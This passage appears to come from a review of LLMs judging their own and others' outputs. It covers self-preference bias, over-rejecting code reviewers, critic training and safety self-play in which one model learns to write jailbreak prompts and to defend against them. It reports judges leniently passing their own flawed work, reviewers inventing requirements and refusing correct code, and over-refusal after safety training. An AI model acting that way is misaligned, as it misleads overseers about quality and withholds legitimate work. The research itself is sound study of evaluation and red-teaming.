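On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few errors were disproportionately made when judging its own work. A developer who chose the most accurate judge for that task would therefore have chosen the one with the strongest self-preference.

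Pombal and colleagues then tested the judges on medical conversations, where many of the criteria are subjective, and used a majority vote of five models as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11, while the Llama models did not favor themselves.

They also asked nine of the judges, for each output, whether the judge had written it. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.9 for outputs that a judge recognized as its own and 0.7 for those it didn't. This fits the idea that recognition causes leniency but doesn't prove it, because recognizable outputs may differ in other ways. Another explanation is that models favor text they find predictable, and their own text usually is. Yet when the team compared only the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still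 1.5.

A judge's general leniency can easily be mistaken for self-preference. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 3,000 replies in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. The three companies' models then scored all the replies for psychological safety from 0 to 5. The Gemini judge gave Gemini's replies an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same replies an average of 3.16.

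But Gemini gave higher scores overall, averaging 4.56 across all 3,000 replies, compared with 4.05 for the GPT judge and 3.67 for the Claude judge. Since each company's model wrote a third of the replies, these averages imply that Gemini scored the other models' replies about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did. Only about 0.4 points of the one-point gap are therefore specific to its own replies.

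Keeman and Keeman describe the Claude judge as mildly self-critical because it scored Claude's replies 0.12 points lower than the other two judges did. But it scored the other models' replies about 0.9 points lower than they did, so by its own strict standard it went easy on itself. Another possible explanation for the smaller gap is that Claude's replies were good enough for all three judges to score them near the top of the scale, where there is little room to disagree.

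### How much of it is uncertainty

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most reported self-preference isn't favoritism. Suppose a judge gets a math problem wrong and must then choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one. It may be unable to tell which is right, so it may vote more or less at random and pick its own about half the time. Earlier studies of self-preference counted those votes for its own answer as bias.

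Their test replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model, a "proxy", and keeps everything else the same. The problem is just as hard, but neither answer is the judge's own. The difference is the part that authorship could explain:

excess = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for the proxy's wrong answer)

The team reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and more than 37,000 comparisons. A few of the results:

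| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65% | 23 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 62% | 19 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 54% | 3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mathematics | 28% | −2 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49% | −18 points |

On average, the proxy accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The results that remained significant were concentrated in larger models, the Qwen2.5 family, and tasks such as exam questions and following instructions. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting helped in some cases but made several Qwen models favor their own outputs more.

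The blind part of Chae and colleagues' experiment supports this argument. Without labels, seven of their ten models scored their own selections higher than others'. The difference disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score and adjusted for how good each model's selections were.

The proxy test can hide some self-preference if the proxy's summaries are better than the judge's. The matching ensures that both lose to the same rival, but they may lose by different margins. GPT-4, for example, was 18 points *less* likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. It may have been hard on itself, or the proxy summaries may have been better than its own. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their proxies were about equally good overall, but their quality could still differ on individual tasks.

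Pombal and colleagues addressed the same objection by sorting the programming outputs into four groups by how hard they were to judge. If difficulty fully explained the results, the ratio should have fallen to 1 within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 14, 15 and 7 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120B, the overall ratio of 6.0 fell to 1.1 in the hardest group but was above 1 in the others. So difficulty explains part of these results, but a substantial bias remains, at least for GPT-5 on code.

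Older studies probably overstated self-preference severely, though some strong models still appear to have it. This doesn't affect the evidence for self-attribution bias, because Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same patch in different places, and the patch is equally hard to judge in all of them.

A wrong answer that gets through the filter does the same damage whether the evaluator was biased toward its own work or unable to recognize the error, but the remedy depends on the cause. A biased evaluator can be replaced by any competent one that doesn't share the bias, while an evaluator that can't tell right answers from wrong ones needs to be replaced by one that is better at it.

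### Fresh contexts and narrower questions

The easiest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. In Khullar and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.99 when it judged its own patches this way. The system has to process the text again, and the evaluator has only the context that the developer copies along with the work.

A fresh context may help less with finding specific mistakes. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviews by the same model in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session did worse, at 21.7%. The evidence is weak because the saved records don't include the model's raw output, and Song had to exclude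 one run. But there is good reason to expect a small difference, because the model hadn't made the errors itself, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias to be weakest on work from other sources.

Another easy remedy is to ask the evaluator narrower questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose the better of two answers that two other models had scored as equally good. Several models that were very good at recognizing quality still favored their own answers. Asking models to compare the answers on one criterion at a time, rather than overall, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. This needs only a new prompt, as does telling the evaluator to be harsher, which the next section covers.

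These were choices between two answers. A filter has an advantage because it usually judges one output on its own. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they checked one against a list of criteria.

### A different model or a panel

Replacing the evaluator with another model removes self-assessment, but the developer then has to pay for and maintain a second model. If that model comes from another company, the developer also has to send users' data to that company.

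*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models gained little from checking their own solutions and often gained more from a checker in another model family. The benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Stronger models were worse at checking themselves but better at checking models from other families. This fits Chen and colleagues' formula in the previous section.

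A different model still has to be good at finding errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up study with the same 150 planted errors, compared new sessions of Claude with reviewers from OpenAI and Google. GPT-5.4 did about as well as Claude, while the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing in its original session. The main benefit came from combining reviewers. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. The problems with the records of Claude's reviews also apply here.

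A panel takes the idea further. If three judges each miss 20% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses only

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10%. If they all miss the same outputs, the panel still misses 20% and costs three times as much.

Real panels fall in between. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. For each judge, the table shows how much more often it wrongly passed its own outputs on the programming problems than outputs from unrelated models. It then shows the same difference when the panel judged those outputs.

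| Judge | Ratio alone | Ratio with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel cut GPT-5's ratio by almost 80%, but the panel was still about four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. On the simple instructions, none of the five reductions was statistically clear. One reason the panel didn't remove the bias is that judges from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Even when every model had failed a criterion, the judges agreed more often than chance would predict about which failures to pass. The accuracy of a panel's members mattered more than how many model families they came from.

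Averaging a panel's scores lets one lenient judge outweigh the others' low scores. In one of Keeman and Keeman's conversations, a user was holding blades and threatening self-harm. The assistant replied warmly but offered no crisis resources and didn't involve the parent who was present. The Gemini judge gave the reply 5 out of 5 for crisis handling, which pulled the three judges' average above 3, and only scores below 2.5 counted as failing. Across all replies involving a crisis, Gemini gave failing scores to 9.7% and Claude to 30.8%. Blocking an output whenever any judge fails it avoids this problem but raises more false alarms. The study compared the judges with a single psychologist who helped design the test, so which judge was right about individual replies is open to dispute.

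### Changing the model's internal activity

The last remedy changes the evaluator while it runs. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as it chose between its own summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's. They computed a "steering vector", a fixed set of numbers, from the difference between biased and unbiased choices and added it to the model's activity at one layer. They then sorted the model's original choices using the majority vote of three other models and counted how many each method reversed. The table shows results for two versions of the vector, one computed from averages and one found by optimization, with prompts that didn't reveal which model wrote each summary.

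| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary reversed | Justified choices of its own summary reversed | Correct choices of the other summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, averaged | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimized | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A good method would reverse all of the model's unjustified choices of its own summary (first column) and none of its justified ones or its correct votes for GPT-3.5 (other two columns). The averaged vector reversed nearly all the model's choices of its own summary, whether or not they were justified. Always picking the other summary would have had much the same effect without needing a judge. The optimized vector left more of the justified choices unchanged but reversed half of the correct votes for GPT-3.5. Further training removed only half of the bias but reversed far fewer correct choices. Reminding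 the model about self-preference in the prompt corrected none of its unjustified choices.

Steering adds almost no computing time, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. Barzdukas and colleagues focused on one small model and one kind of task. A developer would need new labeled examples to build a steering vector for another kind of task.

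## Evaluators told or trained to look for faults

A developer can also counter leniency by prompting the evaluator to look for faults or by training it with rewards for finding them. An evaluator made harsher in this way usually catches more bad outputs. It may have become better at telling bad outputs from good ones, or it may just reject more outputs of every kind, in which case it also blocks more good ones.

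### A lower threshold or better discrimination

Signal detection theory, a model of how an observer decides whether a signal is present, separates these two effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. For a filter, let H be the share of bad outputs that the evaluator flags and FA the share of good outputs that it flags. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

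The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the evaluator tells bad outputs from good ones. The criterion, c, describes its threshold for flagging an output, and is negative when the evaluator leans towards flagging and positive when it leans against it.

An invented example shows the difference:

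| Evaluator | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Lower threshold | 95% | 32% | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Better discrimination | 95% | 10% | 2.9 | −0.2 |

Both changes cut the miss rate from 20% to 5%. But the lower threshold also tripled the false alarms, and a developer with a numerical score could have achieved the same result without a new prompt or training.

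Changing the wording of a prompt seems mostly to move a judge's threshold for finding fault. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts when the instructions went from strict to lenient, and at least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". Even on clear-cut cases, the models changed at least 30% of their verdicts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), longer and more detailed prompts cut the judges' leniency rate from 81% to 52%. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but it averaged 96.5%, so they had little room to improve. Both studies concern judging in general rather than self-assessment.

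What the evaluator reads may also move the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets out two competing predictions about showing the evaluator a long record of the steps behind a piece of work. A convincing record could hide errors, which would lower d′, or each extra step could give the evaluator something else to doubt, which would lower c and raise false alarms on correct work.

A harsher prompt is therefore probably a poor remedy for self-attribution bias. GPT-5 was worse at telling good patches from bad ones when it judged its own, and lowering the threshold for flagging a patch can't fix that.

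### OpenAI's critic

Training can improve discrimination as well as move the threshold. An early example is CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to review code. It quotes passages from an answer and comments on what is wrong with each (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same weights, but later training made them different, so CriticGPT's reviews of ChatGPT's code aren't self-assessment in the strict sense.

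To make most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had an existing critic review the altered code three times, and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code: three written by models and their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it left out any serious problem, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The critic was therefore rewarded for overall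 quality rather than for the number of faults it reported, and the contractors' instructions favored accurate, concise critiques.

Knowing where the bug was helped the contractors agree on which critique was better. In automated tests, critics that the team trained only on unaltered code were much worse at catching bugs.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, typically for about 50 minutes per example. By a rough extrapolation, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to get the same improvement from a larger model without the special training.

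However, critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include both the real bug and a false or trivial one. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. A threshold controls this trade-off. Training also improved discrimination. CriticGPT caught more bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its claims were right. Compared with the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training, CriticGPT made fewer false claims but could also miss more bugs. McAleese and colleagues still called its rate of nitpicks and invented bugs "quite high".

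A developer who wants to use a critic as a filter needs a rule for deciding which answers to block based on its critiques. The simplest rule is to block any answer in which the critic reports a problem. One of the team's experiments suggests how this might work. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

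CriticGPT found many errors that people had overlooked, but about three-quarters of its reports didn't reveal a serious problem. A filter acting on every report would have blocked about three acceptable answers for every bad one. Bad answers were rare in this set, which raises that ratio for any filter. On the other hand, persuasive critiques may have convinced some contractors of problems that weren't there, which would lower it.

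### Setting the balance at the time of use

OpenAI could adjust the balance between missed and invented bugs without retraining the critic. The method, Force Sampling Beam Search, builds many critiques and picks one:

1. The system writes the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations.
2. The reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best two.
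3. The system forces another quotation and samples four continuations of each. It repeats this until it has done four rounds and has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
4. It chooses the critique with the highest value of

reward + m × number of quoted passages

The developer sets m, the amount added to a critique's reward for each passage it quotes. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward of 1.0, and another quotes five and has a reward of 0.4. With m at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the system picks the short critique. With m at 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. Across the four settings of m in the experiments, critiques quoted an average of two to five passages.

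Raising m made the critiques more comprehensive but also increased the number of false claims, much as lowering a threshold does. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would have required a separate set of training data. Combining the critic with a person worked better than any setting of m. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments, and their final critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own.

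### Reviewers that reject correct code

By late 2026, the best models could review short pieces of code while rarely accepting faulty code or rejecting correct code, but many others rejected a lot of correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Both modules in a pair were written to the same specification, but only one passes a simulation test. Most of the faulty modules are real failures by language models. The models saw one module at a time and judged whether it was correct.

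In all, the reviewers rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. The table shows five of the twelve, with d′ and c calculated from Mahmud's error rates:

| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.9 | −1.2 |
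| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.9 | −0.2 |

GPT-4.1 missed only 2 of 114 bugs, fewer than Claude Haiku 5.5, but it rejected 67 of 114 correct modules. It had a very low threshold for rejecting a module and was much worse at telling buggy modules from correct ones. Raising its threshold enough to cut false rejections to 10% would have raised its miss rate to about 27%, if the bell-curve model holds. These estimates are rough because the lowest error rates come from only one to four modules.

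The false rejections commonly occurred because reviewers misapplied the rules of Verilog, objected to legal features of the language, or invented requirements that weren't in the specification, such as a particular style of reset. Mahmud didn't ask for harsh reviews, but the prompts did warn the models not to assume that code works because its syntax is valid. The warning may have encouraged rejections, but Mahmud didn't test a prompt without it.

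Many tests of critics use planted errors, which can be too easy. On 42 of the designs, Mahmud also tested reviewers on correct code with one small automatic change, such as a swapped operator. Reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. But when OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs to try to fool a critic, people found those bugs harder to catch than the natural ones.

Wrong labels can distort the results even more. Six modules in the original set had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These modules accounted for half of the reviewers' apparent misses until Mahmud removed them.

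### Reasons before the verdict

Asking for reasons before the verdict helped most. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first, then a short explanation. Mahmud reversed the order and told the models to trace the code step by step. Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for three models that usually gave short answers, mostly because they made fewer false rejections. It changed little for models that already reasoned at length.

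Mahmud also tested the two changes separately on the three models that improved. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the code while still asking for the verdict first made their replies three times as long but lowered accuracy by about a point. The instruction helped only when the models traced the code before giving a verdict. In 15 replies to the standard prompt, a model gave a verdict and then contradicted it in its explanation. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained why it was faulty. Autoregressive consistency would predict this, since a verdict at the start of a reply influences everything after it.

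Giving reasons first probably did more than change GPT-4.1's threshold. With a d′ of 1.9, moving the threshold alone could have raised its accuracy to about 83% at most, but with reasons first, accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Most of the gain could still have come from a better threshold, and a difference of 3 points on 228 modules could be chance. Chegini and colleagues also found that reasoning can make a classifier worse when the false-alarm rate must be very low.

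Taking a majority vote of five answers from the same model didn't help, because all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules.

A correct rejection can also have a wrong explanation. Mahmud had two other models compare each explanation with the actual bug, and a person checked every explanation the models labeled false. Overall, 94% of the correct rejections identified the real defect. But Llama rejected 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained only 41%. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch most bugs by accident. Wrong explanations hardly matter if the filter only blocks outputs, but if it sends work back with an explanation, the generator may change the wrong thing.

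### A flaw that did not exist

Adding more reviewers, or telling them to attack a claim, doesn't help if they all make the same wrong assumption. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how one person used teams of AI agents to look for security flaws in widely used software. In the first campaign, more than 80 agents examined OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. They reported a "padding oracle", a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching how the software responds.

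The agents unanimously endorsed a flaw that didn't exist. Agarwal's account is inconsistent about how many agents there were. One passage gives more than 80, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, and another gives ten dedicated reviewers. A new instance of the model then disproved the claim by compiling OpenSSL and running three tests, which showed that an attacker could not tell the software's responses apart.

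All the agents had assumed that the software recovers the real key whenever a message passes the padding check. This is true of the original message, but an altered copy that passes produces a wrong key. The wrong key then fails a later check, which looks the same to an attacker as failing the padding check.

The adversarial reviewers' job in this system was to disprove reports of flaws, not to find flaws in the code as a critic would. In a filter, such a reviewer would reduce false alarms but could miss more real flaws. This happened once in Agarwal's work, when reviewers unanimously dismissed a real bug in lcms2, a color-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for ways to exploit the bug, found that 4.8 kilobytes were enough.

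After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting any security flaw. Over the whole project, the reviewers eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 candidate flaws. Nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates were real, so this figure doesn't measure how well the reviewers distinguished real flaws from false ones. The method also changed during the project, and Agarwal didn't test its parts separately. Filters should replace judgment with a test wherever possible, though essays and medical advice can't be tested by running them, as code can.

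### What the reward teaches

The scoring rule used in training can push an evaluator toward flagging everything. Suppose an evaluator gains 1 point for flagging a bad output, loses k points for flagging a good one, and gets nothing for approving an output. As in the earlier calculation for misses and false alarms, flagging raises its expected score when the probability that the output is bad is above k / (1 + k). If k = 1, the evaluator does best by flagging outputs that are more likely bad than good, but if k = 0, it does best by flagging everything.

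In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) included such a penalty when training a model to judge whether the available information supported a claim about cause and effect. Some claims were sound, while others had a statistical flaw, such as ignoring people who hadn't answered a survey. The main test told the model to act on the analysis without asking for an evaluation, so the model had to raise any objections unprompted.

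Yin compared four versions of two 14-billion-parameter models:

| Version | Unsound claims correctly refused | Sound claims wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 | 25% | 8.9% |
| R1-Distill, trained for general reasoning | 10% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on matched claims and answers | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on scrambled claims and answers | 5% | 91.1% |

The version with 1.1% false refusals was trained first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, an automatic judge rewarded it for recognizing insufficient evidence, refusing unsound claims and accepting sound ones. It lost a point for refusing a sound claim.

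The version with 91.1% false refusals was a placebo. It went through the same process, except that Yin had paired the claims with answers that belonged to other claims. It therefore couldn't learn which claims deserved refusal, and it refused nearly all of the sound ones. Because nobody rewarded it for being harsh, the contrast shows the value of correct training examples rather than what happens to a model rewarded only for finding fault.

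Each version judged only 40 unsound claims in the main test, so a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 91%. Only 5 of the 281 sound claims (270 for R1-Distill) came from outside the kind of material used in training, so the 1.1% is weak evidence about unfamiliar claims. The false-refusal rates came from an automatic judge that was unreliable on this material. It rated 56% of the placebo's responses to unsound claims as correct, compared with 5% in a more careful rating by two other model sessions. Those sessions rechecked 18 of the successful version's responses to sound claims and found at most one false refusal.

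The reinforcement learning may have added nothing, since the model already refused all 40 unsound claims after learning from the example answers alone. Training improved the verdicts, but none of the versions did much active checking of numbers or calculations.

### Effects on the rest of the model

In a self-assessment filter, the generator and the evaluator have the same weights, so training the evaluator also changes the generator. A developer could avoid this by training a separate copy, but that copy would no longer be judging its own work. Three studies offer indirect evidence about how such training might affect a model's wider behavior.

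An evaluator shouldn't accept an answer's unsupported claim to be safe. Developers already train models against a related fault, sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training also makes models too stubborn to accept good evidence. They measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user simply disagreed, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing a reference note that supported the right one. They then trained four small models to keep their right answers under pressure.

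The table shows how the rates changed for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. In the last column, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

| Test | Gave in to pressure | Corrected itself after a note | Corrected itself after the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| PopQA (facts about less-known subjects) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
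| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

The training reduced yielding on all four tests, but on fact checking it also made the model much less likely to correct itself. The PopQA results show that this side effect isn't inevitable. Across the three models that became less likely to yield, Ma and colleagues found a trade-off in 9 of 12 cases. The training made the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, yield more often, though it had rarely yielded before.

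Training on both goals together helped, but in 7 of 16 cases the two abilities still didn't improve together. One reason may be that they depend on many of the same neurons. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviors shared 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in each. A model trained to insist on its objections might similarly ignore evidence that an objection was wrong, but Ma and colleagues didn't train evaluators, so this is only an analogy.

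Another possible worry is that a harsher tone makes a model worse in general. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) instead reports, in its main experiment, that training models to be warmer made them less accurate. The researchers rewrote thousands of chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five models on them. The warm models gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and 11 points more often when the user stated a false belief.

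To check that the training process itself wasn't causing the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so a cooler style doesn't seem to reduce accuracy the way a warmer one does. But "cold" here meant neutral, not hostile or quick to find fault. The article's test of refusals of harmful requests covers only the original and warm models, which refused at similar rates.

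In the last study, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer each of 66 statements describing undesirable personality traits with "I do not agree with this statement". The pool of statements included "I find fault with everything", "I contradict others" and "I insult people". During training, an automated attack altered the model's internal activity to push it toward agreeing, and the model learned to disagree anyway. None of the statements mentioned weapons, crime or other harmful requests.

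Attack success on Qwen3-8B fell to nearly zero for direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. The model's refusal rate on 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous also rose from 53% to 66%, so the attacks may have failed partly because the model became more reluctant to answer. More conventional training on harmful requests raised this refusal rate to 99%.

The control experiments by Merzouk and colleagues don't support the idea that teaching a model to reject fault-finding makes it safer, or that teaching it to find fault would make it less safe. Attack success also dropped to a low level when they reversed the labels, so that the model agreed with the bad traits and disagreed with the good ones, and when they shuffled the labels randomly. These versions lost much more of their general ability, as measured by exam questions. The right labels therefore helped preserve the model's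 usefulness, but the reduction in successful attacks didn't depend on which traits the model endorsed.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model to evaluate aggressively and then measured its general safety. Such an experiment would start with several copies of one model and give each the same amount of training:

| Copy | Training |
|---|---|
| Fault-finding | Reward for flagging bad outputs, no penalty for false alarms |
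| Balanced | The same reward, with an equal penalty for false alarms |
| Harsh in tone | The balanced rewards, with verdicts in hostile language |
| Placebo | The balanced rewards, with shuffled labels |
| Control | An unrelated task |

The fault-finding and balanced copies would differ only in the penalty, while the balanced and harsh copies would differ only in tone. The placebo would show how much of any effect comes from training on incorrect labels, and the control would show how much comes from training of any kind.

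The researchers would then test each copy as a generator, with no filter. They would need to measure both attack success and over-refusal. They would also need to test whether each copy yields to pressure and accepts good evidence, as Ma and colleagues did, and whether it behaves badly on subjects unrelated to reviewing. They would need more than 1,000 attempts per copy to reliably distinguish an attack success rate of 5% from one of 8%. They should also repeat the training several times, because two runs with the same data can produce different models.

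Finally, they would test each copy as an evaluator on a fixed set of outputs from the original model and on a new set that the copy had written itself. The fixed set would show whether training had improved the copy's judgment. The new set would show whether that improvement carried over to the outputs the filter would have to judge, which training might also have changed.

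## Training one model to attack and to defend

To make models safer, several teams have trained them not only to find faults but also to write attacks. Ordinary safety training often uses a fixed collection of attacks, so a model can learn to resist those and still fail against new ones. In safety self-play, an attacker rewrites harmful requests to get them past a defender, and both learn from the results. An evaluator judges the outcome. The attacker earns a reward when the defender fails, and the defender earns one when its answer is safe and, in some designs, useful.

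The attacker and the defender can be separate models, or one model following two instructions. If they are one model, developers train the same weights to cause failures and to prevent them, then use those weights to answer users. If the model also judges its own answers, the attack training may affect the filter too.

### Safety Self-Play

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, describe a one-model design called Safety Self-Play. Each round starts with a harmful goal. The model receives an instruction to attack and writes a prompt meant to achieve the goal. The same model then answers that prompt as the defender. A separate language model, which has a list of prohibited uses, scores the answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). The score determines both rewards:

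attack reward = (score − 1) / 4

defense reward = (5 − score) / 4

An answer with a score of 2 earns the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The two rewards always add up to 1, so one role can gain only what the other loses. Training tries to maximize the average, over many harmful goals, of

λ × attack reward + defense reward

where λ sets how much the attack reward counts.

If λ is 1, this sum is 1 whatever the model writes, so training on it as a single score would leave nothing to maximize. The model can learn only if the attack reward adjusts how it writes prompts and the defense reward adjusts how it answers them, though both adjustments change the same weights.

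The system also stores failures and returns to them later. It saves a goal when the attack reward is below 0.5 and an attack prompt when the defense reward is below 0.5. It then gives each saved item a priority:

(1 − latest reward) + √2 × √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of items in the pool and n is the number of times the system has replayed this item. In a pool of 80, an item with a reward of 0.25 and 3 replays has a priority of 2.2. An item with a reward of 0 and 15 replays has a priority of 1.7, so the system doesn't spend all its time on a few hard items.

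Across six published attacks, the average success rate fell from 78% to 2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68% to 2% for Llama3-8B. Without the replays, Qwen's rate was 5%. The tests used the same scoring method as the training, so part of the gain may come from the models learning which responses score well under that method.

The defense reward doesn't include usefulness. Every training goal was harmful and a refusal received the full score, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect defense score. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (*Reflections and Fragments*, 2026) prove that the same is true of any such game that scores only safety on harmful requests, provided refusing is always safe.

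Wang and colleagues' models didn't go that far, but they became less capable. The team tested three of them on six sets of mathematics, coding and knowledge questions, and all 18 scores fell, by 1.6 to 9.2 percentage points. The models also refused about 25% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Four other defenses led to more refusals, but the paper doesn't report a figure for the original models, so it's unclear how much of the over-refusal came from the training.

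### Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one set of weights for both roles, but its system, Self-RedTeam, rewards usefulness. Half of the 26,000 starting prompts are harmless. The attacker rewrites these to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses them. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

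The defender gains or loses one amount for the safety of the answer and another for refusing or complying correctly. If both amounts are 1, the main cases are:

| Request | Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker also gains points if its rewrite keeps the original intent and loses points if it doesn't. This keeps harmful and harmless requests balanced in training, so the defender is less likely to learn to refuse too much. Both roles reason privately before they write and earn a small reward for using the right format.

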